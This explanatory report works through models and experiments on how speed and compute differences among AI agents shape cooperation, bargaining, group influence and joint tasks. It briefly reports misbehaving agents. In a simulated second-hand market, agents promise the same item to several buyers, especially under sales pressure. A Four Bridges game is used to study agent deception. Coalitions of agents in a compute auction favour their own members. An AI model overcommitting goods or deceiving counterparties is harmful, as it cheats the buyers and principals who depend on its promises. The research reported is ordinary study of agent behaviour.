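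Suppose the victim then defects permanently, and let r be the rate at which the parties discount the future, which can include the chance that the relationship ends. Defecting earns T until time L and P afterwards. It doesn't pay if

T − (T − P) · e^(−rL) ≤ R

Rearranging gives the longest lag at which the victim's response still deters defection:

L ≤ (1 ÷ r) · ln((T − P) ÷ (T − R))

For the laptop shops, cooperation means charging 1 and defection means charging 0.667. Then T is 0.556, R is 0.5 and P is 0.444, so the ratio in brackets is 2. Suppose the shops hold a clearance sale that could end at any moment and lasts ten hours on average, so r is 0.1 per hour. The critical lag is then 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9 hours.

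If one shop reacts within a minute and the other only after twelve hours, the fast shop can profit by cutting its price. Over the sale, its average profit rises by about 4%, while the slow shop's falls by about 27%. The slow shop can't profit from a price cut of its own, because the fast shop would respond almost at once. Whether each shop holds back from cutting its price therefore depends on how quickly the other reacts.

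The fast shop may lose from this too. If the slow shop expects a price cut that it can't answer in time, it will charge the low price from the start, and both will earn 0.444 instead of 0.5. The fast shop would then be better off if its rival could react faster.

### Cooperation in a sixty-second game

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) tested how reaction speed affects cooperation among students. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and then changed partners. While both players cooperated, each earned points at a rate of 10. A player who defected alone earned the temptation rate, and the other player earned nothing. If both defected, each earned the punishment rate.

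In the continuous version, players could switch at any time and saw the other's choice almost immediately. Another version divided the minute into eight equal rounds, and players saw each other's choice only at the end of a round. In the last version, they made a single choice for the whole minute. The table shows the median share of time that pairs spent cooperating once the players had some experience.

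| Temptation, punishment | Continuous | Eight rounds | Single choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18, 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14, 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18, 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

In the continuous game, players typically responded to a defection in 0.62 seconds. Most pairs soon began cooperating and continued to do so until the last few seconds. When a player defected before the final ten seconds, the pair eventually resumed cooperation in 85% of cases.

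Standard theory predicts no cooperation at all in a game with a known end. Each player should defect just before the other does, which moves the first defection earlier and earlier until it reaches the start. Friedman and Oprea explain the result by assuming that players don't mind losing a very small amount. If τ is the reaction lag as a share of the minute, a player who cooperates until the other defects loses at most

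(temptation + punishment − 10) × τ

compared with the best possible timing. With rates of 18 and 4 and a lag of 1% of the minute, that is 0.12 points, when full cooperation earns 10. With eight rounds, it is 1.5 points. A player who defects much too early can lose far more.

With some further assumptions, the theory predicts that the share of time spent cooperating falls linearly as the lag grows. Friedman and Oprea tested this by dividing the minute into between 2 and 60 rounds. Cooperation never took hold with two or four rounds. It rose steadily as rounds got shorter, and with one-second rounds it nearly reached the continuous level. The results closely matched the predictions, even though the theory had been worked out from the earlier sessions.

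Both players always had the same lag in these versions, so the experiment doesn't test unequal speed. But the formula for the largest loss can be split into two parts:

(temptation − 10) × rival's lag + punishment × own lag

The first part is the extra income from defecting before the rival can react, and the second is what a player loses before reacting to the rival. Suppose one player takes 1% of the minute to react and the other takes 12.5%. With rates of 18 and 4, the fast player could lose up to 1.04 points by waiting for the other to defect, and the slow player could lose up to 0.58. The fast player therefore has the stronger reason to defect early, though both amounts are much larger than the 0.12 points a player could lose when both react quickly.

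A fast player can also exploit a forgiving partner by defecting briefly and cooperating again before the partner reacts. A few students did this repeatedly, a tactic Friedman and Oprea call "blitzing". They earned only a fraction of a cent each time because their partners were about as fast as they were. An agent that reacts in seconds could gain much more from a partner that checks only once an hour. The partner could remove most of this advantage by reviewing the full record since its last check and responding to every defection.

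### Which side learns faster

How quickly agents revise their strategies can also determine which of them leads. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies an institution, such as a bank, that scores applicants who adapt their behaviour to get a better score. In earlier models, applicants adapt instantly, which makes the bank the leader. Zrnic and colleagues show that the applicants lead instead if the bank updates its scoring much faster than they adapt. A bank that can set how often it updates can therefore choose whether to lead or follow.

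A slow learner can lead only if it judges each choice by the results after the other side has adapted. Suppose the slow laptop shop tries prices of 0.667 and 0.714 for a week each while the fast shop keeps adjusting. It earns 0.444 at the first price and 0.446 at the second, so it learns to charge 0.714. If it updates just as slowly but estimates its profit as though the fast shop's price were fixed, it will conclude that 0.714 is too high and return to 0.667.

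A slower learner can also get a larger share of a joint gain. *The Red King effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) shows this in an evolutionary model of two species that benefit from each other. The slower-evolving species often ends up with more of the benefit, because the faster one adapts to it first.

The same effect could arise between two groups of agents that keep revising how they share gains. Suppose each pair can share $10, and each agent asks for either $6 or $4. If both ask for $6, they get nothing. Otherwise each gets what it asked for. Asking for $6 then earns more on average than asking for $4 only if more than two thirds of the other group ask for $4.

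Suppose half of each group asks for $4 at the start. Asking for $6 earns $3 on average, so agents in both groups begin switching to $4. The share asking for $4 passes two-thirds first in the faster-learning group. From then on, the slower group does better by asking for $6, and the faster group ends up with $4 from each deal.

But if 90% of each group asks for $4 at the start, asking for $6 earns an average of $5.40, and the faster group switches to $6 sooner. Once fewer than two thirds of the faster group ask for $4, the slower group does better by asking for $4, so the faster group ends up with $6. Learning faster therefore helps a group when both sides would initially gain by asking for more, but hurts it when both would initially gain by asking for less.

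## Bargaining between agents of unequal speed and compute

When two agents bargain over the price of a single deal, each counter-offer takes time. If delay reduces what they gain from the deal, the agent that takes longer to make a counter-offer loses more by rejecting a price, so it should settle for less.

### Alternating offers

Suppose Ben is selling a bicycle to Ana. He would accept as little as $300 and she would pay up to $400, so a deal creates a gain of $100 for them to divide. Ana's agent takes 31 seconds to make a counter-offer and Ben's takes 5.5 seconds. One of them will drop out at a random time, on average an hour from now, and the gain will be lost if they haven't agreed by then.

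The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of bargaining by alternating offers in 1982. One side proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes a counter-offer. Rubinstein assumed that every counter-offer takes equally long and that the two sides differ in patience, but the same algebra works for unequal delays.

Let r be the rate at which the gain loses value, here 1/3600 per second. A dollar is then worth

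a = e^(−r × Ana's delay) after Ana's agent has prepared a counter-offer

b = e^(−r × Ben's delay) after Ben's agent has prepared one

Let x be Ana's share when her agent proposes, and y be Ben's share when his agent proposes. If Ben's agent rejects an offer, Ben gets y after a delay, which is worth b·y to him now. Ana's agent therefore has to offer him b·y and no more. The same reasoning applies when Ben's agent proposes, which gives two equations:

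1 − x = b·y

1 − y = a·x

Substituting the second into the first gives

x = (1 − b) ÷ (1 − ab)

Rubinstein proved that the division is unique if neither side can rely on a threat it would not carry out. Ana gets $15.13 if her agent proposes first and $15.00 if Ben's does, so the price is about $385 either way.

When delays are short, 1 − b is close to r × Ben's delay, and 1 − ab is close to r × the sum of both delays. The rate r cancels, leaving

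Ana's share ≈ Ben's delay ÷ (Ana's delay + Ben's delay)

An agent three times as fast as its opponent therefore gets about three quarters of the gain.

| Ana's agent | Ben's agent | Ben's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 s | 5.5 s | 50% | $350 |
| 16.5 s | 5.5 s | 75% | $375 |
| 31 s | 5.5 s | 85% | $385 |
| 31 s | 5.5 s, plus 10 minutes for Ben's approval | 5% | $305 |

In the last row, approving every counter-offer himself costs Ben nearly all of the gain.

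The formula gives the price at which one more counter-offer would cost both sides the same. At $385, waiting 31 seconds would cost Ana 0.86% of her $15, and waiting 5.5 seconds would cost Ben 0.15% of his $85, which is 13 cents in each case. At $350, a counter-offer would cost Ana 43 cents and Ben only 8, so Ben's agent could hold out for more.

### When the advantage disappears

In the model, the agents settle on the first offer, so neither waits. Speed matters only because each agent knows how much the other would lose if an offer were rejected. An agent that doesn't know its opponent's delay can't calculate this loss.

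The prediction also depends on delay reducing the gain at least slightly. If r is exactly zero, a and b both equal 1, the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, and any division is possible. But even a very small positive r gives Ben 85%. In this example, the speed difference moves the price by $35, although a full exchange of counter-offers would destroy only about $1 of the gain, a loss that real agents may well ignore.

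Patience can offset slowness. If the two principals lose value at different rates, the short-delay formula should use each side's delay multiplied by that side's rate. Ana's agent takes almost six times as long to respond as Ben's, but if she loses value a sixth as fast as he does, the two split the gain roughly equally.

Coarse prices can remove the speed advantage entirely. Suppose the agents bargain in whole dollars and both insist on $350. Ana's agent won't accept $351, because waiting to get $350 costs her less than a dollar. Ben's agent won't accept $349, for the same reason. The argument works for every whole-dollar price from $300 to $400, so any of them could be the outcome. Pricing in cents restores most of the advantage, because a delay then costs more than one price step.

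A fixed deadline changes the problem more drastically. Suppose the gain stays at $100 until a deadline that both agents know, then vanishes. Whichever agent makes the last offer can ask for nearly everything, because the other has no time to counter. If Ben's agent opens and both reply as fast as they can, the next offers come from Ana after 31 seconds, Ben after 36.5, Ana after 67.5 and Ben after 73. Ben therefore gets nearly the whole $100 if the deadline is at 60 seconds, but Ana does if it is at 70.

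Ben's offer is the latest one for 31 of every 36.5 seconds, or 85% of the time, so he would usually benefit from a deadline at a random moment. But an agent that knows the deadline can hold back its offer until its opponent has too little time to answer, and a slow agent can do this as well as a fast one.

An outside option also limits the value of speed. If another seller offers Ana a similar bicycle for $370, Ben has to match that price, whether his agent is six or sixty times as fast as hers. Doubling her own agent's speed wouldn't help her either, because under the formula she would then get only $26 of the gain, less than the $30 she can get from the other seller.

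The model also assumes that an agent can always revise its offer. If a slow agent can't, its slowness may help it by committing it to that offer, as it did for the shop that repriced once a week.

### Seconds and rounds

An agent can compute each reply quickly but take many rounds to concede. Five replies from Ben's agent take 27.5 seconds, less than a single reply from Ana's. Most negotiation experiments count rounds, so they measure how quickly an agent concedes rather than how quickly it computes.

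Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested how language models behave when they lose value with each round of negotiation. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The buyer knew more about demand than the seller, and the two had to agree on a quantity and a payment. In most of the experiments, each agent learned from its prompt how much value it would lose per round.

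The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. They lost 21% to 34% of the largest available gain to the extra rounds, depending on how patient the prompts told them to be. Rubinstein's model predicts immediate agreement when each side knows what the other wants. The benchmark already allows for the buyer's private information, so most of the delay came from the agents' own behavior.

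Patience affected the split as bargaining theory predicts. The patience levels in the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced. Liang and Xu point out that a principal can set the patience in the prompt independently of the real cost of waiting. Ana could tell her agent to bargain as though she had all week. The instruction is free, but she may lose money if the agent then haggles for too long.

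In these experiments, the penalty for each round was the same whether the model took one second or sixty. The formula therefore implies that responding in fewer seconds would give an agent no advantage.

### Why longer haggling paid in one benchmark

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, found that agents that closed a deal in about two rounds kept less of the gain than those that took four or five. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, each model haggles over a single price with a simulated opponent. Formulas set the opponent's prices and determine whether it accepts, and a language model only puts those decisions into words. All models face the same opponent, so differences in results come from the models.

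The researchers ran 13 models through 1,800 negotiations each. In a third of these, no price suited both sides, so the right decision was to leave without a deal. They scored the rest by the share of the gain the agent kept. The first two columns of figures below cover negotiations in which the agent was selling and spoke first. The last column covers every negotiation in which a deal was possible.

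| Model | Average rounds | Share of gain kept | Possible deals closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 2.14 | 55% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.39 | at least 75% | 99.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 5.03 | at least 75% | 95.1% |

Doubao conceded quickly, while Claude and GLM opened with high prices and conceded in small steps. In one negotiation, Claude was selling something worth $49.60 to it and $82.60 to the buyer. It asked for $88, then $83, and sold at $79 after four rounds, keeping about 89% of the gain from the trade.

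The comparison doesn't show that extra rounds caused the better results, because the models chose how long to haggle. A high opening price can lead to both a longer negotiation and a better deal. Quick deals can also be good. Gemma 4 31B opened one negotiation at $75, dropped to $68 in the second round, and kept about 84% of the gain. GPT-4o-mini also tended to finish early, but often by walking away, and it closed only 52% of possible deals.

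The benchmark's rules also favour patience, because the simulated opponent becomes more willing to accept as the round limit approaches and the agent loses nothing by using more rounds. In Rubinstein's terms, only the opponent loses by waiting.

In a separate version of the benchmark, seven models ran a small trading business over a series of negotiations, paying a fixed cost per period and another per round. GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the five that never went bankrupt, so the cost per round didn't wipe out the advantage of the models that haggled longest. How far this applies to other markets depends on the size of that cost.

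Zhang and colleagues caution that their round counts don't measure elapsed seconds. They also set models to their highest reasoning effort where possible, which would have made many of them slow to reply in a real-time setting.

### What deadlines do

Time pressure can worsen the deals an agent gets without making it close more of them. Zhang and colleagues had agents negotiate with a simulated opponent, putting more time pressure on the opponent in some negotiations and on the agent in others. Claude Opus 4.6's share of the gain was 73.8% when the opponent was under more pressure and 68.9% when Claude was. Grok 4.20's share fell from 61.4% to 59.5%, which could be chance, and GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed. All three closed about as many deals in both conditions.

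In a market with many buyers, pressure to close can also lead an agent to make promises it can't keep. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace for second-hand goods with 100 agents, each of which could buy and sell. They ran three markets for 30 simulated days and saved the results. They then let each of five models take over the same 20 agents for another week, once with ordinary instructions and once under pressure.

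The instructions for agents under pressure set a target of three sales within five days and two purchases within three days, along with a payment deadline and a price limit. Under these instructions, the number of agreed deals across all models and markets rose from 1,457 to 1,921. Attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, and completed attempts rose from 58 to 95.

Attempted double promises rose only from 4.9% to 5.6% of agreed deals. Had the rate stayed the same, the larger number of deals would still have produced nearly two thirds of the extra attempts. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of deadlines, because the prompt introduced them together with sales targets. An agent told to sell three items has a reason to accept too many offers even if it has plenty of time.

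The market's rules made double promises easy because accepting an offer didn't reserve the item. A seller with one tablet could agree to sell it to one buyer and then to another, and each conversation would look reasonable on its own. One GPT-5.5 seller did this under ordinary instructions. A platform could prevent it, even when agents are in a hurry, by reserving the item as soon as a seller accepts an offer.

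### Stronger and weaker models

A principal can pay for a stronger model as well as a faster one. Experiments that compare models in turn-based negotiations measure the benefits of more computing power but not the effects of the delays that come with it.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell real products such as electronics and cars. The seller knew an estimated wholesale price, and the buyer had a budget. Each model negotiated with every other model in both roles, over 50 products at five budget levels, for up to 30 rounds. Stronger models such as o3 and GPT-4.1 generally got better deals than weaker ones such as GPT-3.5. In a separate test of six versions of Qwen2.5, the larger versions got better deals in both roles.

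The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model changed the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model changed it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. All nine models are now old, but more recent results from TERMS-Bench point in a similar direction, with 12 of the 13 models keeping a larger share of the gain as sellers than as buyers.

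Zhu and colleagues found that buyer agents with larger budgets gave in sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price. A principal who gives an agent a high spending limit may therefore pay more, whichever model the agent runs on.

Model strength also doesn't fully determine who wins. In Liang and Xu's experiments, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2% against the same seller. But Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to strong models from other companies, which made it the weakest seller in those pairings. Stronger models avoided bad contracts more reliably. The weakest group accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

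### Whether people notice a weaker agent

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of the company's San Francisco staff. The marketplace ran for a week in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Each of the 69 participants had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and for how much, and the agents then negotiated in Slack, a workplace messaging service.

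The newsletter Ninzaverse, a weaker source, gives more detail on the design. It describes four parallel runs, only one of which led to real exchanges of goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, half the participants had the smaller and cheaper Haiku 4.5, and they didn't know which model they had.

The stronger agents got better prices, and The Decoder reports that people with weaker agents were unaware that they were losing out. This isn't surprising, since a participant who sold a lamp for $20 couldn't see that a stronger agent might have got $25. A company could notice the difference by comparing many similar purchases, but someone selling a single item has no such comparison to make.

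Smaller models usually generate text faster, so Haiku's users may well have had the faster agents. If so, speed didn't make up for weaker bargaining. But the published accounts don't include response times, and the result might have been different if sellers had accepted the first offer, as many agents in Magentic Marketplace did.

### Bidding for computing time

Agents sometimes bargain over computing power itself. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), several coding agents each had a program to reconstruct, and they had to share one sandbox, a closed environment for running software. An agent needed time in the sandbox to study the original program and to test its own version, so losing a place in the queue slowed its work.

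Each agent had a deadline and a budget of credits. Before each allocation, it stated which place in the queue it wanted, for how long, and how much it would pay. The agents could then exchange private messages before they voted on the order, times and payments. Bids were public, but agents were instructed to keep their remaining credits and deadlines secret.

Kumar and colleagues analysed more than 1,500 runs with eight models and found that an agent with a larger starting budget won early on, but its advantage didn't last. Agents, especially newer ones with a memory of earlier tasks, made lasting agreements about whose turn it was. One agent kept an old promise, writing that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." Another had the higher bid, at 300 credits, but gave up first place because a rival was close to its deadline.

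Such agreements may partly explain why larger budgets lost their advantage, since an agent that owes favours can't always take the place it could afford. Outbidding others early also uses up credits. A richer agent could try to keep its lead by raising its bids each time, but it would spend its credits faster, and its rivals could still vote against it.

The agreements didn't always spread access fairly, because some agents formed coalitions that favoured their members over others with similar needs. An agent with a small budget might then wait even longer than it would in a simple auction.

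In SCARCE, negotiation doesn't count towards an agent's deadline, because when it did, some agents avoided negotiating and relied on the scheduler's default order. Penalizing agents for time spent negotiating can therefore stop them from bargaining at all, a possibility that Rubinstein's model leaves out.

### Testing response time alone

None of these negotiation experiments compares identical agents that differ only in wall-clock latency. They change the model, the prompt, the budget or the cost of a round, so they do not test the prediction that an agent three times as fast gets three quarters of the gain.

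A direct test would have two copies of one model bargain over a deal that loses value every second, with one copy's replies delayed. Researchers would also have to decide what to tell the agents about time, because a language model that receives messages without timestamps may not know that its opponent replied in five seconds while it took thirty. If the faster agent gained only when both agents could see the clock, the gain would come from bargaining strategy of the kind Rubinstein described.

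Experiments with people suggest that timing also affects how negotiators feel about a deal. The psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2002 that negotiators were less satisfied when the other side accepted their first offer immediately, because they thought they could have asked for more. This was true even when their terms were better than those other negotiators had haggled for.

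Pauses can also improve the deal. In 2022, Jared Curhan and colleagues reported that silences of at least three seconds helped negotiators find agreements worth more to both sides. They attributed this to people thinking more carefully during the pause. The benefit arises when there are several issues to trade off, such as price and delivery date, because when price is the only issue, any gain for one side is a loss for the other.

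If Ana reads the messages herself and sees that Ben's agent accepted her offer after only five seconds, she might regret making it. Ben could have his agent wait another half minute, which would reduce his gain in the earlier example by less than 1%. But if only Ana's agent reads the reply, waiting may have no benefit.

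## Speaking turns and influence in group decisions

Agents haggling over a price take turns because each offer needs an answer, but in a group discussion without a chair, an agent can post a message as soon as it has written one. A faster agent therefore speaks earlier and more often, which may give its opinion more weight in the group's decision.

If one agent needs 3 seconds to read the conversation and reply, and another needs 10, the fast agent will post three messages before the slow agent posts its first, which will be based on outdated information.

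### A model of message shares

Suppose each message moves every listener the same fraction ε of the way towards the speaker:

new opinion = old opinion + ε × (speaker's opinion − old opinion)

When an agent speaks, its own opinion stays the same. If the order of speakers is random, each agent's expected weight in the final consensus equals its share of all messages.

To see why, take a fast agent with opinion f and a slow one with opinion s, and let p be the fast agent's share of the messages. Consider the weighted average p·f + (1 − p)·s. With probability p, the fast agent speaks next, and the slow agent's move changes the average by (1 − p)·ε·(f − s). With probability 1 − p, the slow agent speaks, and the fast agent's move changes the average by p·ε·(s − f). The expected change is

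p·(1 − p)·ε·(f − s) + (1 − p)·p·ε·(s − f) = 0

The average therefore stays the same in expectation, and once the agents agree, it equals their shared opinion. The same argument works for larger groups.

If the fast agent posts 13 messages and the slow one posts 4, their weights are 13/17 and 4/17, or 76% and 24%. If they are setting an office party budget, and the fast agent starts at $1,000 and the slow one at $2,000, the expected result is about $1,235, compared with $1,500 if both posted equally often. In a group of four, an agent that posts 13 messages while the others post 4 each has a weight of 52%, more than the other three combined.

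The random order matters because earlier messages have more influence. With two agents, each message closes a fraction ε of the remaining gap, so the m-th message closes ε·(1 − ε)^(m − 1) of the original gap. Suppose the fast agent posts three messages before each of the slow agent's four, and one more at the end. If listeners move 20% of the way each time, the fast agent's weight rises from 76% under random order to 83%. If they move halfway, it rises to 93%, because the agents have nearly agreed before the slow one posts.

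### Speed and survival in Four Bridges

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with this kind of open discussion, built mainly to study deception. Four agents stand on a platform surrounded by four rooms. Three rooms hold food, and the fourth is the "death room". One agent, the informed agent, knows which room that is. An agent scores 2 points for being alone in a food room, 1 for sharing it with one other agent, and 0 if three or more agents enter it. An agent loses a point for entering the death room or failing to vote.

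The agents talk for 35 seconds, then have another 35 seconds in which they can also vote for a room. Each vote is final, and everyone sees it immediately. The game runs in real time on the Minecraft engine. Eight models took part in 392 runs, with four different models in each.

GPT-5.6 Terra was the fastest, with a median latency of 2.4 seconds and a median of 13 turns per run. Grok 4.6 was the slowest, with medians of 8.7 seconds and 4 turns. The number of turns therefore varied with speed roughly as in the simple model, although some turns were votes rather than messages.

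The link between speed and survival was much weaker. As an uninformed agent, the fastest model entered the death room in 33% of runs and the slowest in 39%, a gap that chance could easily produce with 147 runs per model. The second-fastest model entered it in 25% of runs and one of the two slowest in 34%. Among informed agents, the share that ended up alone in a food room ranged from 86% to 100%, with no pattern by speed.

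Survival is a poor measure of influence in this game, however, because an uninformed agent could persuade the others to let it have the room it wanted and still end up in the death room. Speaking early might help an agent survive, but even a large advantage in speed would make only a modest difference. Suppose all four agents claim separate rooms and keep to their claims. An uninformed agent that claims first has a 25% chance of picking the death room. If the informed agent then claims a safe room, the remaining two agents each have a 37.5% chance of getting the death room.

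The game also has an undisclosed 45-second grace period, so slow models can vote after the announced deadline without losing a point.

Casey and colleagues caution that they compared whole models, so they can't separate the effect of a model's speed from that of its disposition. Dispositions varied widely. When uninformed, Claude Opus 5 opened with a plan for the others 95% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Luna went along with other agents' proposals 82% of the time. Terra opened with a plan and then pushed back against other proposals in 21% of runs when uninformed and 80% when informed, a change that its speed can hardly explain.

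The results also show that messages don't all influence listeners equally, so Terra's extra turns would give it little influence if the other agents didn't believe it. Even when the informed agent named the death room outright, at least one other agent entered it in 81% of runs. In another version, the researchers told all the agents that one of them knew which room it was. In the 229 of those runs where the informed agent was honest, another agent entered the death room in only one.

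### Why a slower model can still lead

Larger models usually take longer to respond, but they may also be harder to sway. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Is the Influencer?* with a naming game, in which agents gradually settle on a shared label for something. The labels were meaningless strings such as "fmhja", so no answer was correct and knowledge gave no advantage.

Each group had 24 agents, with eight running on each of a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. Each agent's memory held the last 20 labels it had heard, and the researchers initially filled it with a label assigned to that agent's model. In each interaction, one agent said a label and another agent added it to its memory. The researchers ran 108 trials for each of seven model families, including Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini.

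The strongest model's label won most often in every family. With Google's Gemma 4 models, the group settled on the largest model's label in 78% of trials, versus 33% expected by chance. The result also held with only two labels and a memory of six. The group settled on Claude Opus 5's label over that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 39 of 48 trials.

The program in this game picked each speaker and listener at random, so every agent spoke equally often on average, whatever its latency. The message-share model would therefore predict equal influence, but the stronger models had more. Something other than speaking time gave them that influence. The experiment doesn't show whether they would keep it if faster models could speak more often.

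Minegishi and colleagues attribute the result to how consistently a model repeats the majority label in its memory. If a share m of the memory holds one of two labels, their formula for the chance that the agent says that label is

m + w · m · (1 − m) · (2m − 1)

where w is the model's "assertion strength". An agent with w = 0 simply repeats labels in proportion to its memory. The researchers estimate w at 3.44 for the largest Gemma model and 2.52 for the smallest. If 60% of the memory holds one label, the large model says it 77% of the time and the small one 72%. Labels from other agents therefore change the large model's speech less. The estimates come from the same trials whose results they explain, so they don't independently confirm the theory.

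The message-share model can include this kind of resistance by giving each agent its own ε, the fraction it moves when it hears a message. An agent's weight is then proportional to

share of messages ÷ own ε

A slow agent with 4 turns can have as much influence as a fast one with 13 if it moves less than a third as far after each message it hears. If this formula applied to the Claude result, Haiku would have to speak about 4.3 times as often as Opus to have equal influence. This is only a rough guide, because agents in the naming game amplify majorities instead of moving steadily towards each speaker.

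Differences in model size mattered mainly when they were large. When the researchers mixed three similarly sized models from different families, the models won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, which is close to chance. The agents exchanged only single labels, so none could win by making a better argument.

### How far agents move towards their peers

Speaking early matters more if agents change their minds easily. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of three language-model agents with 500 human group chats. The main task was a logic puzzle in which the group must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other.

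The study estimated how an agent's choice of each card depended on its previous choice, its choice before the discussion and the average choice of its peers. Language models followed their peers more closely than people did, agreed sooner and shared less of the information that only one member had. In 65% of the model groups, a majority at some point settled on an answer that wasn't the best one.

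A correct minority answer succeeded mainly when an agent repeated it early. This suggests that a slow agent with the right answer might speak too late, but the study didn't test that, because response speed didn't affect who spoke. Agents asked to speak by giving a priority from 1 to 5, and a facilitator program chose among them, favouring those that hadn't spoken recently when priorities were equal.

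When agents bid for speaking turns, a high bid is an unreliable sign that an agent has something useful to add. Tak and colleagues found that agents with a better answer than the majority made somewhat higher bids than others, averaging 2.23 compared with 1.85, but that wrong agents generally bid higher than correct ones.

Agents often adopted their peers' mistakes. In a separate test on analogies, small models (4 to 32 billion parameters) followed a majority with a better answer 86% of the time and a majority with a worse one 80% of the time. In a thousand puzzle groups that mixed the stronger GPT-5 with smaller models, agents still usually followed the majority, but almost never towards a worse answer. With just one GPT-5 agent, groups that included two smaller Qwen models reached 94% to 97% accuracy. An agent's influence may depend more on having the correct answer than on speaking often,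 provided the other agents can recognise that the answer is correct.

### An agent that holds back

A fast agent can choose to stay silent. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) built one that decides when to join a conversation among people. They tested it in 21 online games of Mafia, in which a few players secretly belong to a mafia and the others try to identify them and vote them out. Each game had 7 to 12 players, including the agent, which ran on the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

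The agent repeatedly prompts the model to decide whether to send a message or wait. The prompt encourages speaking if the agent has sent less than an equal share of the messages (1/n with n players left) and listening if it has sent more. Before posting, the agent waits one second for each word in the message, roughly as long as a person would take to type it.

The agent sent an average of 4.28 messages in each daytime discussion, compared with 4.54 for human players. But its messages averaged 10.7 words and the humans' 4.2, so it wrote more than twice as many words per discussion as a human player did. It won about as often as the human players, and only 59.6% of their guesses about which player was the agent were correct.

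Sending fewer messages may have helped the agent survive. The group was more likely to vote out the player who had sent the most messages, which contradicts the idea that each extra message adds influence. Players may also have sent more messages because they were already under suspicion and had more reason to speak. And Mafia gives players reasons to distrust a talkative member that a team choosing a supplier may not have.

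The typing delay also makes replies outdated, because Eckhaus and colleagues don't let the agent revise a message while it waits. An eleven-word reply therefore misses at least the last eleven seconds of conversation. If the agent waited before reading the latest messages instead of after writing its reply, it could speak just as rarely and its replies would be less outdated.

### Delaying one agent in a group

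Researchers could isolate the effect of speed more easily by using a group of identical models and delaying one agent chosen at random. Wang and colleagues did something similar in their shooting game when they delayed a single model's actions. In a discussion, researchers could assign starting opinions at random and measure how strongly the final decision depends on the delayed agent's opinion. If the weight of that opinion fell in line with the agent's share of the messages, the result would support the simple model.

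The same group would also have to repeat the discussion with the same message limit for every agent. If the delayed agent still lost influence, it would be because it spoke later or replied to outdated messages, not because it spoke less. Delaying what the agent reads in some runs and what it posts in others would help separate those two causes. Researchers could then replace the delayed agent with a larger model to find out how much of the other agents' extra speaking time its stronger influence can offset.

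Casey and colleagues came close to such a test in one respect when they ran an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, in their game with and without an add-on that trained it to be honest. The add-on slowed the model's output by about a third, and its calls per game fell from 7.8 to 5.2. But it also made the model reveal the death room in almost every run, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the delay. Researchers could use the game's timestamps to compare a model's faster and slower runs, but a model may respond slowly because it faces a harder situation, a problem that random delays would avoid.

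A basic experiment could start two agents with different labels and record which label both finally adopt. If they adopt the faster agent's label 76% of the time, about thirty discussions would usually be enough to distinguish that rate from the 50% expected if speed had no effect. The rate rises to 83% when the fast agent regularly speaks first and listeners move 20% of the way toward the speaker's position. Distinguishing 76% from 83% would take a few hundred discussions.

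## Fast and slow agents working on one task

Agents that divide a task between them often have to wait for the slowest one, because the result is incomplete until the last part arrives, whereas a group discussing a decision can reach it without its slowest member. When agents divide a task, a slow agent can delay the fast ones, and a fast agent can spoil a slow one's work.

### Waiting for the slowest agent

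Suppose Ana and Ben are placing a joint order, and the shop needs confirmation from both of their agents. If the agents' response times are exponentially distributed, with means of 31 and 5.5 seconds, the expected wait for both is

31 + 5.5 − 1 ÷ (1/31 + 1/5.5) = 31.8 seconds

The subtracted term is the average time until the first of the two replies. Doubling the speed of Ana's agent would cut the wait to 16.9 seconds, while doubling the speed of Ben's would cut it only to 31.2. A group that can pay to speed up only one agent should therefore choose its slowest.

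Engineers call the slowest member of such a group a straggler. Even a group of identical agents will have one by chance. Suppose n agents each take an average time m. While all n are working, the first finishes after m ÷ n on average. The others are then as far from finishing as when they started, because exponential times have no memory, so the next finishes after another m ÷ (n − 1), and so on. Adding these up gives

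expected wait = m × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n)

For ten agents, the wait is 2.93 times the average subtask time. If each subtask takes a minute on average, the whole job takes almost three minutes, and for an average of one of those minutes, nine agents are waiting for the tenth. Ten agents therefore finish only 3.4 times as fast as one agent doing the subtasks in sequence. The speedup is greater if the subtask times vary less.

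Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent divides a question among three to five subagents that search at the same time, then waits for all of them to finish. One slow search can delay the whole system, and the lead agent can't redirect the other subagents while it waits. Anthropic accepted this because it made coordination simpler. Letting agents continue independently would remove the wait but make it harder to combine results and stop errors from spreading.

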